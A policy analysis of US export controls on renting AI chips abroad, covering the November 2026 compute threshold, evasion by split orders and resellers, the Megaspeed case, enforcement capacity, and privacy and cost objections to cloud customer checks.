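Suppose a Malaysian company runs one data centre in Johor, with 2,000 H100s that it bought in 2025. One tenant is a company registered in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Hangzhou. The tenant develops language models, so the exemption for recommender systems does not apply. The tenant is the operator's only customer from a restricted country.

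| Date | H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 400 | 6.3 million | Establish who owns the tenant; no licence needed for the service |
| March 2027 | 700 | 11.1 million | Still no licence, but there is room for fewer than 60 more chips |
| June 2027 | 800 | 12.6 million | Obtain a licence before the total passes 12 million |

The operator first has to trace the tenant's ownership to Hangzhou in December, while the order is still small and well before it needs a licence. Otherwise it won't know that the threshold matters, because the tenant's documents are Singaporean, and section 744.24 wouldn't apply to a Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent even if it rented all 2,000 chips. If the tenant refuses to name its parent and pays from an account in China, the operator would struggle to claim later that it had no reason to suspect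 anything.

In June the tenant wants another 100 chips, which are already in the building and have been serving a Malaysian bank. Giving them to the tenant would take its total above 12 million TPP and change the use of chips that the operator imported legally two years earlier. The operator can apply for a licence while the tenant waits, keep the tenant at 700 chips, or offer the extra 100 to another customer.

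If a second Chinese-owned tenant rented 200 chips, a cautious operator would limit the first tenant to about 560, in case the threshold applies to all such customers combined. The first tenant could also cross the threshold without renting more machines if the operator replaced its H100s with faster chips.

If the tenant had already been using 800 chips on November 18, 2026, the operator could have continued the service under the 90-day provision while it sought a licence. A new service of the same size that began in December would have no such grace period.

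Finally, if the operator wanted to buy 1,000 new chips for this tenant, it would be subject to the other half of the November rule, which restricts shipments to Malaysia whatever the customer's nationality.

### Five more countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau believes these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone may pass the chips on to a forbidden user. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores the licence requirements that applied to two other groups of countries before the Diffusion Rule.

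Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence, provided that the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. They have no such exemption from the control on remote access. For a data centre in Johor, the two requirements combine like this:

| Who operates it | New chips arriving in Malaysia | Renting 800 H100s to a Chinese-owned developer |
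|---|---|---|
| American company | No licence, if the exporter files reports | Licence |
| Malaysian company | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence, as since November 2023 | Licence |

The exemption favours American cloud companies largely regardless of how carefully they check their customers. A Malaysian operator must wait for a licence to buy chips even if its identity checks are stricter than those of an American competitor that needs no licence. The US government may reasonably find it easier to punish an American company if something goes wrong, but the rule gives the Malaysian operator no automatic way to qualify for the same treatment.

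The bureau also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible responses include import restrictions, further licence requirements and adding companies to the Entity List. The bureau can thus press foreign governments to supervise their data centres, although it cannot order them to do so.

### How governments responded

Malaysia had the most at stake, because its data centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021. The industry was already under pressure before the rule appeared. On November 12 Malaysia's trade minister was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A day later, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported bankers' estimates that about half of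 the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. Lenders were already expecting controls of some kind, and an investigation into smuggling through the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had alarmed the industry.

After the announcement, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply. He argued that the rule would give investors clear direction, but he also planned to ask Washington for clarification on licences and on services to third parties. His ministry would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once it knew the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari said he had seen no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally. However, tenants who rent computing remotely don't need to move chips, so Chinese companies could be using the machines even if no chips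 were re-exported.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia could accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies be exported only to the United States. He would not accept similar limits on investors from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The remote-access control and the new country licence apply to chips going into data centres and into Malaysia, not to where chips made in Malaysian factories are sent. Anwar may have been describing a separate trade demand, since he referred to negotiations and existing agreements and had raised the matter with President Trump in Manila. His remarks suggest that Malaysia will help to police American chips more readily than it will turn away Chinese companies.

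### What the rule may do to Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers had used overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips they could not import. How much a laboratory loses under the rule depends on whether its suppliers obtain licences and how much capacity it can keep below the threshold.

The research company SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that was delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 240,000 H100s for three years. But the figure covers barely two weeks, when nobody yet knew how the bureau would treat applications, and it combines delays with cancellations. Some of those contracts may go ahead once the bureau decides the first licence applications.

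SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their finished models overseas. The threshold makes this plausible because a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, which would exceed 12 million TPP in almost any data centre. Inference can run on separate groups of machines, so a developer could serve its foreign users from several unconnected sites with fewer than 760 H100s in each. The users of some products may also be overseas.

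Laboratories that train models in China can use Chinese chips, apply for H200-class chips under the January policy, or turn to restricted chips that have already entered China despite the controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that these restricted chips amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware. If that estimate is close, a laboratory with the right contacts has an alternative to renting abroad, and the rule will hurt law-abiding laboratories most.

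In January the administration opened a route for Chinese companies to own H200-class chips inside China, where the United States cannot monitor their use or switch them off. In November it restricted their access to rented chips in third countries, where a provider can do both. Egan and Heim had argued in 2023 that renting gives the exporting country more control than selling. By that reasoning, the administration should have opened the rental route and restricted sales. The best defence of the policy is that both routes now require a licence, so officials can set amounts and conditions for each. The result will depend on how many licences they grant, and by early December they had had little time to decide on applications.

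### What the rule leaves out

The November rule licenses chips according to their use. It does not create a general duty for cloud companies to identify customers, log workloads or report training runs. An operator with no customers from restricted countries must check enough to be confident that it has none, but section 744.24 requires nothing more. The operator could, for example, host the world's largest training run for a Brazilian company without reporting what the company was training.

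Even in the Johor case, officials cannot directly monitor when the tenant goes from 700 chips to 800. They would learn of it from the licence application, questions about the operator's next chip purchase, or an investigation. A careful operator will keep records of ownership and capacity to protect itself, but it does not have to record how many operations the tenant performed.

Chips inside the United States also appear to fall outside the new control. They have not been exported, and an "in-country" transfer in these regulations means one within a foreign country. The bureau describes the rule as applying to "overseas data centers". A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia would therefore still seem to benefit from the bureau's 2009 position. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows that position but does not, on its face, completely overturn it. The unfinished 2024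 proposal on foreign cloud customers would have covered the Virginia contract.

The bureau could still get more information through licences. The January rule shows that it is willing to require customer checks and lists of remote users in return for permission to export. If it attached similar conditions to licences under section 744.24, the operator in Johor might have to report its tenant's use every month. But those reports would cover only customers for whom somebody had applied for a licence.

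## Split orders, resellers and weak enforcement

A customer can avoid a licence, a report or an identity check without lying, either by placing several orders that are each too small to trigger the rules or by renting from a reseller. Every document may be genuine, and every provider may have done what the rules require. To detect this, somebody has to add up the orders or follow the contracts to the last user, and providers have little reason to do so if nobody punishes them for failing to.

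### Structuring

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. As Egan and Heim recount, people began dividing their cash between accounts or days to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime, even when the money was earned honestly.

Egan and Heim expected some customers to divide a large computing project into smaller ones that stay below the threshold. A customer can spread the work across several accounts or providers, or over a longer time.

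A split order is easiest to catch when all the accounts are with one provider. If the accounts are all used to work on one model, their machines have to exchange data over the provider's network. The provider may also notice that the same people log in to the accounts or that the same company pays for them.

Orders split across several providers are harder to detect. The table shows three ways to perform 10^26 operations on H100s, which takes about 38,000 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation.

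| How the customer divides the work | What each provider sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 38,000 chips for 30 days at each of three providers in turn | A third of the threshold, below the first warning at 50% | The rate of use |
| 12,700 chips for 90 days at three providers at once | A third of the threshold, at a third of the rate | Only a combined record |
| 9,400 chips for a year at one provider | The full amount, built up slowly | A running total |

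Providers that tracked the rate of computing use as well as the total would catch a customer who moves to a new one every 30 days, because each provider would see on the first day that 38,000 chips could reach the threshold within 90 days.

Monitoring the rate alone would miss the customer with 9,400 chips, whose use never looks exceptional. The running total would reveal it, provided the total does not reset too often. If the count started again each January, a customer could keep 9,000 chips busy for two years and perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations without crossing the threshold. Few developers would choose to train a frontier model that slowly, since newer chips and faster rivals would overtake them.

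The US rule of November 2026 works more like a limit on the rate of computing, because it counts the chips a customer can access. A Chinese-owned company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators, and each order would fall below the threshold of about 760. An operator would have less reason for suspicion than a bank clerk who sees someone deposit $9,500 three times a week, because the operator sees only its own 700 chips and an honest company's lawyer might also advise staying under a licence threshold. American export regulations forbid actions intended to evade them, so splitting the order could still be illegal, but officials would have to find all the contracts and prove the customer's intent.

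### Comparing customers without sharing the list

Cloud providers would have to compare records to notice that a customer is using three of them at once. But they are competitors, and a provider that learned how many chips a rival's customer rents could use that to poach the customer or adjust its own prices. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges.

Egan and Heim looked to cybersecurity for a way to share information without raising antitrust concerns. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have stated that companies may share information about cyber threats, and that a well-designed scheme is unlikely to raise such concerns. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to work with both agencies on similar guidance for computing, and suggested that Congress could also protect such sharing by law. The comparison is imperfect because a record of chip-hours is commercially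 valuable in itself, while a warning about a computer virus contains nothing about prices or customers.

Private set intersection would reduce what the providers reveal. In one common version, each provider uses its own secret key to turn its customers' tax numbers into codes. The providers exchange these codes, and each encodes the other's list again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same double code. The other codes remain meaningless to the provider that receives them.

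A list of shared customers would not be very useful by itself, because large developers routinely rent from more than one provider and many of the matches would be familiar names. Providers need to know whether a customer's combined use is above the threshold. Cryptographic methods can also add up the figures attached to matching entries without disclosing each provider's share, but only if the entries match. Two subsidiaries with different tax numbers would look like two customers unless each provider had already traced them to the same parent, and a shell company makes that harder.

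The government could avoid much of the antitrust problem by collecting the totals itself. Banks send their cash reports to FinCEN, which can add up deposits at different banks without telling one bank about another's customers. A computing regulator could do the same for the few customers above, say, a fifth of the threshold. Neither of the 2024 federal proposals would have produced such a record for all large customers. Even a complete American record would miss computing rented from foreign companies that have no duty to report.

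### When the customer is a reseller

Many small businesses rent through a reseller because it bills them in their own currency or helps them set up their software. To the provider, the reseller is a real company with a good reason to want far more chips than it could use itself, so an unusually large order raises few questions.

The provider can ask who rents from the reseller, as Egan and Heim propose, but the answer is only as reliable as the reseller's own checks, and it becomes less reliable with each further company in the chain. The provider can also compare the answer with how the chips are used. If a reseller claims to serve 200 small firms but all its chips are working together on one job, the provider has good reason to ask which firm is running it.

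The provider's customer can also be new to business on this scale. In March 2026, w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report on TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance. The Journal's sources said ByteDance was working with the Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud to deploy about 500 systems containing 36,000 chips. Aolani planned to buy the machines from Aivres, which assembles servers with Nvidia chips. A spokesperson said Aolani was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, a twenty-fifth of the new order's value.

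A seller could have guessed from those figures that one large tenant was behind the purchase. An identity check would have revealed ByteDance, a well-known company, but it would not have stopped the rental, because US rules did not then bar ByteDance from renting chips in Malaysia.

One of Egan and Heim's warning signs, large transfers of data to or from a country of concern, may not appear if customers carry the data on hard drives. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models there and planned to take the finished models home. If that is right, a provider monitoring internet traffic would have seen little. Malaysia's government said at the time that it was checking the reports.

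### Megaspeed of Singapore

The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion by 2025. It also found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

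Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. AsiaOne carried its report as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China.

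The total includes deposits, loans and about $300 million in cloud contracts between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it does not measure chips bought. Still, the amount of computing power is large relative to the threshold in the November 2026 rule. If each of the 615 systems holds 72 chips, as in the ByteDance deal, they contain about 44,000 chips. At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, five of those systems would exceed the threshold.

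Investigators want to know whether Megaspeed sent chips on to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) alleged in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that it had diverted them through shell companies and subsidiaries. Bloomberg found a gap between the capacity of Megaspeed's declared data centres and the amount of hardware it imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The gap is a good reason to count the chips, but it does not show where they went. Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. This is stronger evidence that restricted chips reached China than that Megaspeed supplied them.

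The US government put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List in November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed the offences they were investigating, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. Their investigation of the company continues.

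The records do not show who used the computing power or whether they were in China. Aivres, one of Megaspeed's suppliers, knew it was selling to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed knew it was dealing with Apex. Anyone who looked up Apex could have found its connection to Alibaba. Alibaba may have used the capacity itself or supplied it to someone else. Before November 2026, American law generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, so nobody in this chain had a clear legal duty to identify the end user.

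### Training over distant sites

Dividing one training run among several providers is difficult because the machines have to exchange results. A full copy of a model with 72 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 144 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If distant sites exchanged that much after every step, their chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

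Developers can avoid this by having each site train alone for many steps and then send only a compressed summary of the changes. A summary one-hundredth of the original size takes about 12 seconds to send. Google DeepMind published an influential method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023.

Others have since used related methods over the ordinary internet. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using machines on several continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations. The Covenant-72B project reported in 2026 that it had trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but only about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of 10^26. Both projects are public, but a developer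 that spread out its training to avoid attention would not announce it.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, as the training of Beam showed. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning on scattered machines.

A large company can also link its own data centres. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was linking sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin to work on the same training job. The cluster threshold in the 2023 US order might not have covered these sites, but the November 2026 rule counts linked data centres together.

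The main gap is that a developer can split its order among unrelated operators, and how much this matters depends on the threshold. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer that rented just under 760 H100s from each operator would need about 50 operators, even if the distance between them didn't reduce efficiency. It would have to negotiate a contract with each one, and each would add to the risk of discovery. For 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, it would need only five or six. Distributed training has therefore done little so far to weaken rules aimed at the largest models. It is a much more serious problem for the November rule, which is meant to limit companies that may be content with smaller models.

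### Who checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security, a small agency with many other jobs, would have to find these arrangements. Its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Much of the recent money went to controls on Russia and to a new office for technology supply chains. GAO also found that the bureau had no long-term plan for its workforce.

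The bureau has been asking for much more money and staff. For 2026, it requested $303 million and 830 positions (BIS, 2025). It received $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). For 2027, it wants $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, as *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports. In Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That may be true, but it would also give the bureau a reason to pursue large companies over small foreign operators that can't pay.

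In June 2025 the bureau had only 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). These officers monitor compliance with controls on many kinds of goods. Malaysia alone has approved 117 data centre projects.

The main inspection tool is the post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. An inspector can count chips and compare serial numbers with the sales records, which works well against smuggling. The visit works badly against forbidden rentals because a chip looks the same whoever is using it. To enforce the November rule, the inspector also needs the operator's contracts, the tenants' ownership papers and a record of which chips each tenant could use.

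American inspectors have no general right to inspect companies in other countries. The visit to Megaspeed on June 24, 2025 was voluntary, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and its police were investigating possible false declarations under Singaporean law.

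The ministry describes poor cooperation in both directions. The United States had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and Singapore since February 2025, but Singapore first learned of the American interest on the day of the visit. Singapore's police needed information from Supermicro, an American server company, about machines that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. They say Supermicro gave only limited help and that repeated requests to the US authorities achieved little.

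In a joint statement quoted in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026), the US Commerce and Justice Departments say that monitoring for diversion led them to open the Megaspeed case. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. But some former Commerce Department officials accuse the department of failing to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

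Whichever account is fairer, the process was slow. The government put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after inspectors visited it, which is enough time for a developer to finish several large training runs.

### Would one large fine be enough?

Bank reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, which suggests that one fine can change an industry's behaviour quickly. Egan and Heim conclude that a computing regulator should be willing to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations, while coaching companies that are trying to comply.

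Export-control penalties could easily match the Bank of Boston's, which would be about $1.5 million today after inflation. Renting out 800 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour brings in $14 million. The main US export-control law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, so if officials treated the rental contract as the transaction, the operator could owe $28 million. BIS has shown that it will impose penalties of this size. Bosch agreed to pay it $36.2 million over sensors that needed a licence, even though the company had reported itself.

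But banks already had a clear duty to report, and they handled so much cash that a bank that filed nothing stood out. Cloud companies have no general duty under US law to report large customers, so fines would have no comparable duty to enforce. If Congress created such a duty with a high threshold, most providers would have nothing to report in a normal year. Officials could not tell from a lack of reports whether a provider was honest or negligent, so they would have to inspect some providers. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither the US order nor the EU's AI Act had developed robust spot checks.

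The precedent fits large American cloud companies best, because they have assets the government can reach and want to avoid bad publicity. A small operator in Johor may have no assets or reputation in the United States. But it needs more chips, so the threat of an Entity List entry may deter it more than a fine. Megaspeed now needs a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and officials will presume that its applications should be denied. It has also lost business partners. Its landlord, a data centre company owned by Bain Capital, removed it as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*.

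Penalties work better when companies understand what they are supposed to do. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. This is a problem for the November rule, because even specialist lawyers are unsure how to calculate its threshold.

Employees may notice what an inspector can't, since the salesperson who negotiated a contract often knows who the real user is, and an engineer can see that a reseller's chips all serve one client. Banking again offers a model for the rewards that Egan and Heim suggested. In 2022 Congress increased the payments for reporting money laundering. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill to give people who report illegal chip exports between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. A 10% reward on a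 $28 million fine would be $2.8 million, a strong incentive for an engineer in Malaysia. But the reward is worth nothing if the operator can't pay the fine, and American law may not protect that engineer from being fired or sued at home.

Most chip cases so far have concerned physical goods. In November 2026 the US government counted 17 people charged in six investigations, all over alleged smuggling. A penalty purely for renting out chips would have been hard to justify earlier, because the government did not treat renting as an export. Once the grace period for existing services ends in February 2027, officials can pursue operators that continue without a licence, provided they can detect them.

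## Cost, privacy and customers moving abroad

Better enforcement is worth funding only if cloud companies should be checking their customers at all. In April 2024, trade groups and digital-rights organisations disputed this in comments on the Commerce Department's proposal for foreign cloud customers. Most supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but thought the proposal would cost too much, expose innocent people's data and drive customers abroad. These objections are much stronger against identity checks on every foreign customer than against a scheme covering only a few very large ones.

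### Who would have had to check

The proposal covered services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", but did not explain the phrase. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group known as the i2Coalition, warned that a broad reading could cover blogging platforms and online folders for family photos. The department's low estimate was that the rules would apply to 25 providers. The coalition thought the definition better matched a census category with over 17,000 companies. The department planned to have two full-time employees monitor compliance.

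According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, the rules would have less immediate effect on the many customers and software companies that rely on rented infrastructure than on the providers themselves. But a small web host could not have relied on this narrower reading if the department disagreed.

Providers could adjust their checks to the risk, but the department did not say what checks each level of risk required. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected careful providers to demand documents from everyone, since fines could reach $250,000 per violation. That would include Americans, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign until it has checked them all.

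Providers often don't know who their resellers' customers are. The reseller signs up the customer and collects the payment, and it keeps its customer list from the provider, which could use it to win those customers for itself. To solve this, resellers could do the checks and report their few largest customers directly to the government, instead of through the American provider as in the 2024 proposal.

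### What a check costs

The department estimated that checking one customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared this with a 2022 survey of banks, in which a single review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Neither set of figures is a good guide, because nobody can trace the owners behind a foreign holding company in 20 minutes, and a bank's review may cover things the proposal left out, such as how a client became rich.

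Setting up the checks would cost more. One coalition member estimated that a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. At $1 million each, 25 providers would spend $25 million and 17,000 would spend $17 billion, so the total cost depends far more on how the rules define a provider than on the price of a check.

The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone. Heim and colleagues limit their scheme to the few companies that can build frontier models, and expect this to remove much of the burden. The table compares a $10-a-month rental of a small server with the 110,000-chip São Paulo contract described earlier.

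| | Small server | São Paulo contract |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the contract | $120 a year | $211 million |
| A $39 check, as a share of that value | 33% | 0.00002% |
| A $4,500 check, as a share of that value | 3,750% | 0.002% |

The reply therefore works for large customers, even if each check costs as much as the banks' most expensive ones. It doesn't work for the 2024 identity checks, which had no threshold and so covered small customers too. Heim and colleagues don't defend those checks. They mention the criticism in a footnote and limit their analysis to frontier AI.

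The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also asked for a threshold. It urged the department to drop the identity checks or narrow them sharply (Voci, 2024). Under its proposal, providers would report a foreign customer only for training a model with a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations, on export-controlled chips within a limited time, such as three months. They would report the amount of computing and the type of hardware, but not the customer's training methods or security practices, which providers can't see.

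The time limit would stop a provider from reporting a customer who slowly passes the threshold doing other work. But it would also let customers easily avoid being reported by spreading a large job over more time. A customer who needs 38,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days could rent 28,500 and finish in 120 days, without exceeding the threshold in any three-month period. Voci also wanted reports only on customers from "countries of concern", which would probably have excluded the São Paulo company.

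The two business groups gave different but compatible accounts of what providers can see. The coalition told the department that providers cannot monitor customers' workloads and should be able to rely on what customers declare. Voci accepted that providers can see how much computing a customer uses and on which chips. A provider can count chip-hours without knowing whether the resulting model could help a hacker.

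### Would the checks stop criminals?

Voci argues that identity checks depend on criminals telling the truth about themselves. State-backed hackers often take over a real customer's account instead of opening their own, so they appear to be Americans. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, had "serious concerns" about whether the checks would work. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Washington think tank ITIF supports the department's goal but expects its methods to be ineffective.

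The critics relied mainly on a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications. The committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers and would expand the market for stolen identities. But it said nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of the trade-offs. Its conclusion is therefore an informed opinion, and the lack of studies is not evidence for or against the checks.

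Several commenters preferred the proposed exemption for providers that run their own programmes against abuse. Those programmes look for suspicious behaviour, so they can catch a hijacked account that has passed every identity check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) calls for minimum requirements, time to meet them and a fair procedure before officials withdraw an exemption. The coalition noted that one of the warning signs an exempt provider had to consider was a suspicious identity document, which the provider would see only if it still collected identity documents.

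The best general argument for a legal duty is that providers may not bear the social costs of offering anonymous accounts, a point the International Center for Law & Economics made in comments on an earlier stage of the rule. A provider keeps the rent from a hacker's server while the hacker's victims bear the damage, so it has too little reason to look closely. This supports requiring providers to act against abuse, but it doesn't show that collecting names is the right way to do it.

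The objection about stolen accounts is much weaker against a scheme that covers only frontier-scale computing. A thief can run an attack from one hijacked server, but few companies would overlook a bill for a large training run on their account.

### Personal data

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American digital-rights group, thought it disproportionate to keep data on all foreign customers because a few might be hackers. It also argued that keeping payment details and log-in records for two years after a customer left would have made providers attractive targets for the hackers the government wanted to stop. The group wanted providers to keep less data, and for a shorter period.

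The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that foreign visitors can get a US driving licence, so Americans would have had little besides a passport or green card to prove their status. This worry was somewhat overstated, since the proposal also counted anyone located in the United States as a US person. But a driving licence doesn't show where its owner is today, so a cautious provider might still have asked for a passport. The Center also wanted providers to destroy their copies of identity documents promptly, partly to protect journalists and dissidents.

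The privacy risks were greater for people outside the United States. The department thought its definition covered proxy services, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared it would extend to virtual private networks, which people under repressive governments use to hide their internet traffic. Some might stop using them if they had to give their names. In its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the Global Network Initiative warned that governments would probably demand the stored data and that the rule could harm civil society groups around the world. A rule about AI training could exclude these services, because they can't be used to train large models.

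### Reports without a warrant

The reports on AI training had a legal problem under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act prohibits companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant. It makes exceptions for customer consent and a few situations such as imminent danger to life. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, pointed out that the act's description of these companies closely matches infrastructure as a service. Salgado had run Google's law-enforcement and security work, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies.

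Salgado and Litt argued that an executive order or regulation cannot override a statute. The department relied on a statute, the emergency-powers law of the 1970s, but they argued that courts normally favor a later, more specific law, here the 1986 act, over an earlier, more general one. A provider would therefore have had to choose between breaking the 1986 act by filing a report and risking a fine by not filing one. They allowed that the department might have an answer, but found none in the proposal.

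The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that officials could still have used subpoenas. But they would have had to know whom to ask about, and the reports were supposed to provide that information. The 2024 reports would have covered every large foreign training run, whether or not anyone suspected the customer, which worries privacy advocates. By contrast, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, Congress banned the bulk collection of certain communications records in 2015 and has since required intelligence agencies to specify a person, account or device.

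Congress could solve the problem by adding an exception to the 1986 act, as it did for reports of child sexual abuse material. Officials could also ask the developer to report on itself, the approach taken in the department's second proposal of 2024 and the later state laws. The 1986 act would not prevent this, because the developer would be disclosing its own information. If something looked wrong, officials could subpoena the provider's records to check the developer's report.

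### European data law and distrust of Washington

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates a second conflict. Companies must have a legal ground to process personal data, collect only what they need and delete it when they no longer need it. A legal obligation is one ground, but only if it comes from EU law or a member state's law, so an American regulation isn't enough by itself. The provider would have to find another ground and justify keeping the data for two years after the customer had left.

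Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme mostly concerns companies, while the GDPR protects individuals, and that providers already hold the billing data needed for much of the scheme. If a developer in Paris rents 40,000 chips, the number of chips and the hours it uses them reveal almost nothing about any individual, so Heim and colleagues are right about measuring computing. But identity checks involve personal data, such as the home addresses of the developer's founders and log-in records that can be traced to its engineers. A narrow scheme would collect such data on perhaps a few hundred people instead of millions, but it would still need a lawful basis for doing so.

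Reporting the data could cause political trouble even if it were legal. European courts have struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans well enough. The EU's General Court upheld a third in September 2025, but new American reporting duties could give its opponents another argument against it. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to access more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

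*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes a similar backlash in France against the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps American authorities get data from servers abroad. In 2024 a group of French experts warned President Macron that the American plans for AI reporting threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Commercial interests may have played a part, because the French developer Mistral had influence with Macron. But a French company could also reasonably object to telling a foreign government when it will train its next model.

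### When the provider is also a rival

Compliance usually costs small companies more in proportion to their size. A $1 million programme would take a tenth of annual revenue from a web host that earns $10 million, but a negligible share from Amazon. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had about two-thirds of the cloud market in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. Voci therefore asked for duties that vary with a provider's size and risk.

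A high threshold would largely remove this disadvantage, because a small web host can't supply the computing power for a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues therefore expect little effect on competition. The November 2026 rule favours American companies more directly, through its licence exemption in five countries.

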